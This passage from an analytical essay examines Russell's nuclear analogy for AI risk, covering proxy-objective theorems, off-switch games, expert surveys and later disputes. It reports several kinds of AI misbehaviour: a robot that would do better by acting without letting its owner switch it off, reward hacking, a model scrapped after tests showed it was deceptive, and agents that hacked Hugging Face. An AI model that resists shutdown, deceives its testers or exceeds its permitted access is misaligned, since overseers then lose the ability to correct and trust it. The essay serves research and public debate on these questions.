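If the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower limit. The proof uses the same reasoning as for *c*, which the machine could keep converting into *a* or *b* as long as any remained.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the machine eventually drives human utility below any given level, however low. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, this happens whichever attributes the designer put in the proxy exactly when the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Certain kinds of diminishing returns guarantee this, since extra *a* adds less and less utility while further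 losses of *c* keep reducing it.

The proviso about the lower limit matters because the size of the harm depends on how much worse the neglected attributes can become. In the table, the true value stops at zero because the amount of *c* can't be negative. The same limit bounds the loss in a simplified version of the paper's own example, a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1. If the others can't fall below zero, the total is then 14.1, which is a substantial loss but not a catastrophe. The theorem therefore supports Russell on the direction of the harm but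 does not by itself establish its size.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can avoid the harm. One way is to require the machine to leave every omitted attribute as it was, although this is hard when nobody has a full list. Another is to keep replacing the proxy, each time naming the attributes people currently care about most. At (2, 2, 8) in the table, *a* and *b* are scarce, so *a* × *b* is a good proxy. At (4, 4, 4), a little more of any of the three is worth the same, and people should stop the machine. Replacing the proxy works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective. A machine that resists shutdown violates the last condition, so each of Russell's two problems makes the other harder to fix.

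The NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) were mostly favourable, and one reviewer saw the paper as a concrete model of ideas from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). The meta-review included a doubt about how far the results apply to current systems.

A newer theorem by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, addresses that doubt more directly. It covers any fixed objective that scores outcomes, whether programmers wrote it or a system learned it from human ratings. Under conditions they specify, a sufficiently capable machine pursuing such an objective causes a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In their illustration, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange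 the world to suit that objective. The danger comes from the machine's competence, and they prove that limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces good results.

Marklund and colleagues write that their results cover any objective that current industrial training produces. But the theorem assumes a machine that fully maximises its objective, which trained models may not do. It also does not cover objectives that score actions directly, as when a model learns to imitate people.

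### How researchers judged the argument

The theorists mostly cite *Human Compatible*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell thank Russell for advice but do not cite the Edge essay. The "Russell 2014" in the reference list of *TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023) is a white paper on value alignment, not the Edge essay.

The essay itself has influenced the literature through surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) showed AI experts an extract and asked for their views on the problem it described. A third thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI. Sixty-three per cent thought it was less valuable to work on at the time, and only about 8 per cent thought it was more valuable.

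Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023 with a summary of the argument. By then 57 per cent rated the problem harder than others, and 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important in the field. Most respondents evidently accepted the problem Russell described but not the priority he gave it, since they still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. The size of the change is uncertain because the new survey drew on more conferences and only 15 per cent of those invited took part.

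### Alignment and the containment of fusion

Russell ends his essay optimistically, expecting alignment to become an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is an intrinsic part of nuclear fusion research.

Fusion joins light nuclei in a gas heated to more than 100 million degrees. Magnetic fields hold the gas away from the walls of the device, because if it touches them, it cools and the reaction stops. Fusion researchers therefore have to work on containment whether or not they care about safety. A misaligned AI system, by contrast, can work well enough to sell, and its owner may notice nothing wrong. A fission reactor is a closer match to AI, since one with a dangerous design can produce electricity for years.

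Russell anticipates part of this objection when he writes that even relatively unintelligent systems will need alignment if they operate among people. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he gave the example of a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. One or two such incidents would stop people buying the robots, so manufacturers have a strong financial reason to get the robots' values right. A self-driving car that ignored its passengers' comfort or the safety of pedestrians would be just as hard to sell.

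This answer works for failures that customers can see and blame on the product, but not for harm that is slow, hidden, or done to people other than the customer. Russell himself gave a counterexample in 2019, when he wrote that social media algorithms had learned to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences. Companies kept using them. He also pointed out that after the Chernobyl disaster the nuclear industry added capacity at about a tenth of its earlier rate. That shows how much an industry can lose by neglecting safety, but the nuclear industry learned this from an accident.

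Russell told Quanta Magazine that he also didn't yet know whether success with simple machines would carry over to more intelligent ones. Those might continue to behave well, he said, or they might need ever better value functions.

### Learning what people want

In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. It eventually collected nearly 7,000 signatures. Elon Musk, who signed it, funded a round of grants, and about 300 research groups had applied for them by the end of March.

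The main difficulty with the phrase "provably aligned" appears in the research agenda behind the letter. Russell and colleagues explain there that a proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements". The assumptions may be false, or the requirements may be wrong. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to collect as much dirt as possible, and which can empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. A proof that it maximises the dirt collected would be correct even though the floor would still be dirty. Nobody can prove that the requirements are right, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check them against.

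Russell told Quanta Magazine that he had meant the phrase to be "deliberately provocative". He hoped to prove only that a machine could learn most of people's values from their behaviour, and that a machine with the basics right could not be very harmful. His intended method was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a score and finds behaviour that raises it, whereas in the inverse version it observes behaviour and works out what score the person seems to be raising. A robot that watches its owner grind beans every morning can infer that the owner values coffee. But it has to assume that people usually do what is best for them, and their mistakes can mislead it.

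Russell still expected designers to install the result: "I think we will have to build in these value functions." He later changed his mind. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016, and in *Human Compatible* he called "putting in values" the mistake to avoid. The book proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour.

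Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues put this into mathematical form in 2016 and 2017. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a payoff, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose a robot assigns its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10.

- carry out the plan without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
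- let the owner decide whether to switch it off: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Unlike the delivery robot, this one benefits from letting its owner control the switch, because the owner knows something it doesn't. But if the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, and once *e* exceeds 0.4 the robot does better by acting alone. A robot that is certain of its owner's wishes expects to gain nothing by asking, even if it is wrong about them. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that programming errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command in this way.

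People also want different things. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observed that most technical work assumed one person and one machine. Russell's answer, as Nathan Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, is that a machine could learn a separate model of preferences for each person on Earth, and that conflicts between people require trade-offs whoever makes the decision. But writing with Critch, Russell conceded that aligning individual systems is not enough. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market.

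### Proof and testing in 2026

The leading AI companies have not built their models as assistance games. They train them on human text, ratings, written principles and automatically scored tasks, then test how they behave. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Yang, Zhang and Ye (2026) credit current methods with making models safer and more helpful on average, but argue that evaluating average cases hides failures where values conflict, people disagree or the facts are uncertain. They tested four current models on 91 difficult cases and found that ordinary measures of helpfulness and safety could miss the models' failures.

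A perfect test score is also weaker evidence than a proof. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 3 in 10,000. This bound applies only if real use resembles the tests.

Training still relies on proxy objectives. In reinforcement learning, the reward stands in for what people want, and according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it, which researchers call reward hacking. Marklund and colleagues note that most examples in earlier research are harmless and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. These cases support Russell's claim that machines exploit what an objective leaves out, but his argument that the damage will be catastrophic or irreversible still depends on theory.

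Russell has continued to work towards guarantees, and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI stays within the specification. A proof is still only as good as the model and the specification, as in 2015. But the specification can now rule out particular harms, which is more realistic than proving alignment with everything people value. Russell and his co-authors add that technical solutions will not be enough unless developers worldwide adopt them.

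## How the comparison was retold and disputed, 2015 to 2026

Russell kept using the story against a series of opponents after 2014, and Rutherford's claim grew stronger in the retelling. An early version appears on a slide from his talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, under the objection "It'll never happen". The slide lists Rutherford's remark, dated 11 September 1933, then Szilard's idea, dated 12 September, and then Szilard's undated memory of going home with little doubt that the world was headed for grief. Szilard was describing the experiment of March 1939, nearly five and a half years later, but anyone reading the slide would think he despaired on the night he had the idea.

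In 2015, answering Edge's annual question, Russell used the story against people who, like Brooks, saw no risk to humanity for centuries. He described Rutherford's remark as a "confident assertion" that nobody would ever feasibly extract atomic energy. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), he used it against people who think superintelligence will never happen, and wrote that Rutherford spoke "with utter confidence". Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gave the longest version, in which Szilard reads The Times over breakfast at a hotel on Russell Square. The prevailing view in that version is that tapping the energy is impossible, until Szilard goes for a walk and the problem is "essentially solved". In an interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell said that Rutherford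 had "stated categorically" that extracting atomic energy was impossible.

This claim is stronger than the reports of 1933, the fullest of which limited the verdict to one method or to the knowledge of the time. The difference matters because the verdict is still correct about firing protons at lithium and is wrong only when extended to every possible method. "Essentially solved" overstates what Szilard had done, since he had no fuel and spent five years failing to find one. Journalists have gone further. Fortson, who interviewed Russell for The Times of London in about 2019, wrote that Rutherford had dismissed nuclear fission, which nobody discovered until after his death, and that Szilard "worked out how to do it" the next day.

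Russell's forecasts in these years were cautious. He wrote in *Scientific American* that there were probably decades to plan. In *Human Compatible* he thought success "quite unlikely" in the next few years, and he told Fortson that superintelligent machines would arrive in his children's lifetime, adding that he was probably wrong. He compares AI researchers who deny that the field will succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. The passengers should object even if the driver is probably right, so this argument doesn't depend on the Rutherford example.

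### The exchange with Etzioni

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review to show that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat to humanity. He relied on a survey with one question, whose details AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* sets out. In March the main American association of AI researchers had sent it, on his behalf, to 193 of its Fellows. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty replied:

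- in the next 10 years: none
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent (6 people)
- in more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent (54 people)
- never: 25 per cent (20 people)

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell, who had been one of the 54, replied in November with Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that Etzioni's survey had not asked about any threat. Bostrom's survey had, and more than half of its respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad. Russell's own answer showed that someone could expect superintelligence to arrive late and still worry about it. They also suggested that Etzioni could just as well have run the headline that 75 per cent of experts think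 superintelligence is inevitable. That reading is about as loose as his, because respondents had no way to answer "perhaps".

Dafoe and Russell then brought in Rutherford as a warning against claiming that a powerful technology will never come to fruition. This is a fair answer to the 20 Fellows who chose "never", but Etzioni's claim was that nobody needed to plan for something more than 25 years away. The useful fact against that claim is that Hiroshima was bombed just under twelve years after Rutherford's speech. Physicists surveyed in 1933 would probably have put atomic bombs in the same two categories, "more than 25 years" and "never". The article's best reply to Etzioni, though, concerns climate change. By his logic, Dafoe and Russell wrote, people should also ignore its catastrophic risks.

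Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and defended his survey as unique data. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences, and he did not mention Rutherford.

### Other people's versions

Tom Chivers, a science writer, used the story to advise laypeople in UnHerd in 2025. He asks the reader to imagine being an educated person in the early 1930s. Frederick Soddy, a radiochemist who had worked with Rutherford, had argued since 1909 that atomic energy could power cities or blow them up, and Rutherford disagreed. A layperson couldn't judge the physics and could find an expert on either side. Chivers argues that the right response is uncertainty, and that anyone truly uncertain whether a technology could destroy the world should be a little scared.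 He sees laypeople in the same position today, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warning of extinction and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them, calling the idea "preposterously ridiculous".

Soddy and Rutherford disagreed less than Chivers implies. Both knew that the nucleus held a great deal of energy, and neither knew how to release it. In 1904 Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled this energy could destroy the earth, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would, as the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita recounts in *Why would anyone build it?* (2026). Rutherford had better evidence in 1933, because he could count the protons that missed. He was still wrong about the outcome, which supports Chivers, because a sound argument against known methods doesn't rule out unknown ones. The weak point in Chivers's argument is the step from disagreement to fear, since a single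 dissenting expert can be found for almost any catastrophe. His argument needs the dissenters to be numerous and to have reasons, and both are true for AI. Chivers himself thinks humanity will most likely survive.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses a different conversation. When I. I. Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about Szilard's chain reaction, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The page concludes that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. It explicitly rejects the broader lesson that every remote possibility deserves worry.

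The page places the conversation soon after Szilard's idea and describes Hitler as Germany's "new chancellor". The conversation took place early in 1939, when Fermi had just reached New York and physicists had just heard about fission. Fermi had a physical reason for doubt, because nobody had yet detected neutrons from fission. A single event also does not refute a forecast of 10 per cent. Fermi's mistake was to say "Nuts!", which treated a 10 per cent chance as zero.

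A footnote responds to readers who defend Fermi by arguing that the Earth would already have exploded if chain reactions were possible. Rutherford had reassured himself with the same argument in 1922. The footnote's answer is that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't. This is right, but chain reactions have also occurred naturally. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon sustained them for long periods without exploding.

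People were still retelling the original story in February 2026, when the blog post *Overnight Breakthroughs* (Nick R.J., 2026) paired Rutherford's remark with Szilard's recollection of the street crossing. The recollection weakens the title's claim of an overnight breakthrough, because Szilard goes on to say that he "didn't see at the moment" how anyone would find the right element.

Tallarita asks a newer question, why people build something they believe could destroy civilization, and looks for the answer in Rhodes's history of the bomb. One reason is fear of the enemy. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that Britain might not want to use such a weapon because it would kill so many civilians, but then argued that Germany might be making one. Another reason is a sense of inevitability. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, concluded in the spring of 1941 that some country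 would build the bomb, and he took sleeping pills every night for at least 28 years. In 1943 he was leading the British mission to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it.

Russell has moved in the same direction. He used Chernobyl as his nuclear example in a December 2025 interview for The Times, Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. The head of an AI company had told him that none of the companies could leave the race and that only a disaster on that scale would bring regulation. Russell reasoned that if people accept a yearly chance of one in ten million for a nuclear meltdown, they should accept at most one in 100 million to one in a billion for extinction. By that standard, he put current AI at 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per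 cent over a century. Chief executives named in the article gave 10 to 25 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he accused governments of letting companies play "Russian roulette" with the human race.

In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive. "I think it's about time", Russell said in The Information's article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, whose headline attributes that possibility to him. Russell wrote in 2019 that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy. If he is right, the warning applies to people who have given up hope of making AI safe as well as to people who doubt that anyone can build it.

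### How typical was 1933?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander began his review of *Human Compatible*, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), by half-jokingly citing the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. Rutherford, who had just turned 62, fits the rule, but people repeat his remark because it was wrong, and hardly anyone retells a dismissal that turned out to be correct.

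Nobody seems to have counted how often experts' dismissals fail. The nearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to forecast AI. Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on the group's search through 37 technological trends for events that clearly brought more progress at once than the earlier trend would have brought in a century. The group found ten, from the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC to a new superconductor in 1987, including the first nuclear weapons. In the thousand years before 1945, the power of explosives by weight had risen from about half that of TNT to about twice, or two doublings. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. That was a further increase of a little over eleven doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts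 the figure at about 7,000 years, but notes that the bomb was not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar.

So jumps on this scale do happen, but ten in 37 trends is not a rate for technology in general. The group paid bounties for examples of jumps, so its collection probably contains too many. Grace also warns that much of the data is unreliable, although she would be surprised if corrections changed the list by more than three entries. And a jump need not surprise experts. The list includes the SS Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, and that jump happened because Isambard Kingdom Brunel decided to build it.

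Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, separates two nuclear comparisons that people tend to confuse. One is the jump in explosive power between 1940 and 1945. The other, which Yudkowsky has used, is the moment when a single pile of uranium goes from almost inert to highly reactive. Russell's story is instead about the time between Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy and Szilard's idea of a chain reaction. The LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the bomb's suddenness came partly from the effort to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity, but a critic there objects that the author chose the time window and the measure to fit a narrative.

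Fusion power shows the opposite error. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy-one years later, no fusion power station supplies a grid. Bhabha knew far more about the physics of fusion than Szilard knew about which element could sustain a chain reaction, so understanding the principle does not make the engineering quick.

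Russell gives examples of both errors from AI in the same chapter as the Rutherford story. The organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College expected one summer's work to bring a significant advance on problems that were still unsolved in 2019. A 1973 report for the British government correctly found that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers promised. Some experts had not expected a program to beat the world's leading Go players before 2097, but DeepMind's did so in 2016 and 2017. This record supports wide uncertainty about when superintelligence might arrive, but gives no reason to expect it early.

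### Differences between the bomb and AI

Direct criticism of the Rutherford story is scarce. The fullest critique of a related comparison is *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 essay by Joseph Martin, a historian of science, and Marta Halina, a philosopher. They were answering people who wanted a crash programme to develop AI, and their first example is Etzioni.

| | Manhattan Project | AI, according to Martin and Halina |
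|---|---|---|
| Science | Nearly complete by 1942 | Nobody understands the principles of intelligence |
| Problem | Clear, with an unmistakable test of success | No agreement on what would count as success |
| Experts | Concentrated in one secret effort | Spread across competing companies |
| Money | About $30 billion today, all for one project | Nothing close to that for any one project |
| Motive | Fear of a German bomb | No comparable fear |

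The first difference does little to weaken Russell's analogy, because he compares AI with nuclear physics in 1933, not 1942. In 1933 physicists didn't know about fission, so they too lacked the essential principle. The difference over money is weaker now than it was. Whitworth reports a prediction that investment in AI will reach £3 trillion by 2028, and puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $26 billion in today's money. As for motive, the company head who told Russell that nobody could leave the race described something like the fear that drove Frisch and Peierls, but of competitors rather than Germany.

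The most serious difference between the two cases is that AI still lacks a clear target. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions of artificial general intelligence are "all over the map". Fermi's team could use the multiplication factor to measure how far each experimental pile was from a self-sustaining chain reaction. AI researchers have many benchmarks but no equivalent number, so neither optimists nor sceptics can say how much progress is still needed, and confident forecasts of either "two years" or "centuries" are hard to defend.

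Martin and Halina accept the comparison with the bomb in one respect, that the scientists who built it failed to control its use, even though a group of them in Chicago had warned in the Franck Report of the arms race that would follow. For most purposes they prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and governments regulated later. The grid is a good model of how AI spreads through an economy, but it leaves out the danger Russell has in mind, since no part of a grid pursues an objective.

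In *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a review of *Human Compatible* in Nature, the ethicist David Leslie (2019) doubted that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He called Russell's definition of intelligence dizzyingly inconsistent. Russell counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and then describes such machines doing idiotic things. Russell had conceded the oddity in his 2015 answer for Edge, where he wrote that a machine converting the universe into paper clips would be making decisions that were "just plain dumb". But a machine that is very good at achieving the objective it was given is dangerous whether or not people call it intelligent.

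### The forecasts of 2014 in December 2026

Nobody can strictly refute Brooks's forecast before its few hundred years are up, but his expectations for the meantime are easier to check. In 2014 he thought that, with spectacular luck, AI with the intentionality of a lizard might exist in thirty years. Twelve years later, AI was solving mathematical problems that had "stumped our brightest mathematicians for decades", as the journalist Ian Leslie (2026) wrote that August in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*. That summer OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Whether or not such agents want anything, they can pursue a goal through steps far beyond a lizard's abilities.

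Musk forecast something "seriously dangerous" within ten years, but that period ended in 2024, before the Hugging Face incident or anything like it. Russell told Whitworth in December 2025 that language models might have "reached pretty much the plateau" because they had used up the world's good text, but results in 2026 showed further progress. The 80 Fellows Etzioni surveyed were right that no machine would meet Bostrom's definition in the ten years to March 2026. Sixty of them expected one eventually and 20 expected that it would never happen, a disagreement that remains unresolved.

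Eminent experts still disagree. In September 2026, for the CBS News report *AI risks*, Pogue (2026) interviewed Hinton about the dangers and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI programme, about whether to take such warnings seriously. The following month Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Russell's university, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Libération (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026). Jordan blamed the Hugging Face hack on bad engineering, saying that OpenAI had let its agents do whatever they liked and encouraged them. In Hinton's route to superintelligence, researchers copy the brain in silicon, multiply the copies and pool what they learn, but Jordan said none of these steps is credible.

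Jordan may be right about every step, but he has ruled out only one route, as Rutherford ruled out protons, and the companies are following others. This is the most useful lesson of the 1933 story for the present debate, though it can't show that any of the other routes will work.

The achievements in mathematics don't show it either. Mathematicians can check a proof, and a system can train on problems with checkable answers, but Bostrom's definition also includes general wisdom and social skills. Ian Leslie finds that arguments about what AI can do tend to become arguments about definitions: sceptics say that solving such problems isn't what they meant by reasoning, and enthusiasts say "not yet" about anything AI can't do.

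The development closest to a chain reaction would be AI that speeds up AI research, so each generation of systems helps build a better one. The statistician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Jeff Kaufman notes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects one to start in 2027 because of recent progress in automating AI research. Whether an explosion starts depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Szilard faced the same kind of question about uranium in January 1939, but he could answer it in an evening with a neutron source and a screen.
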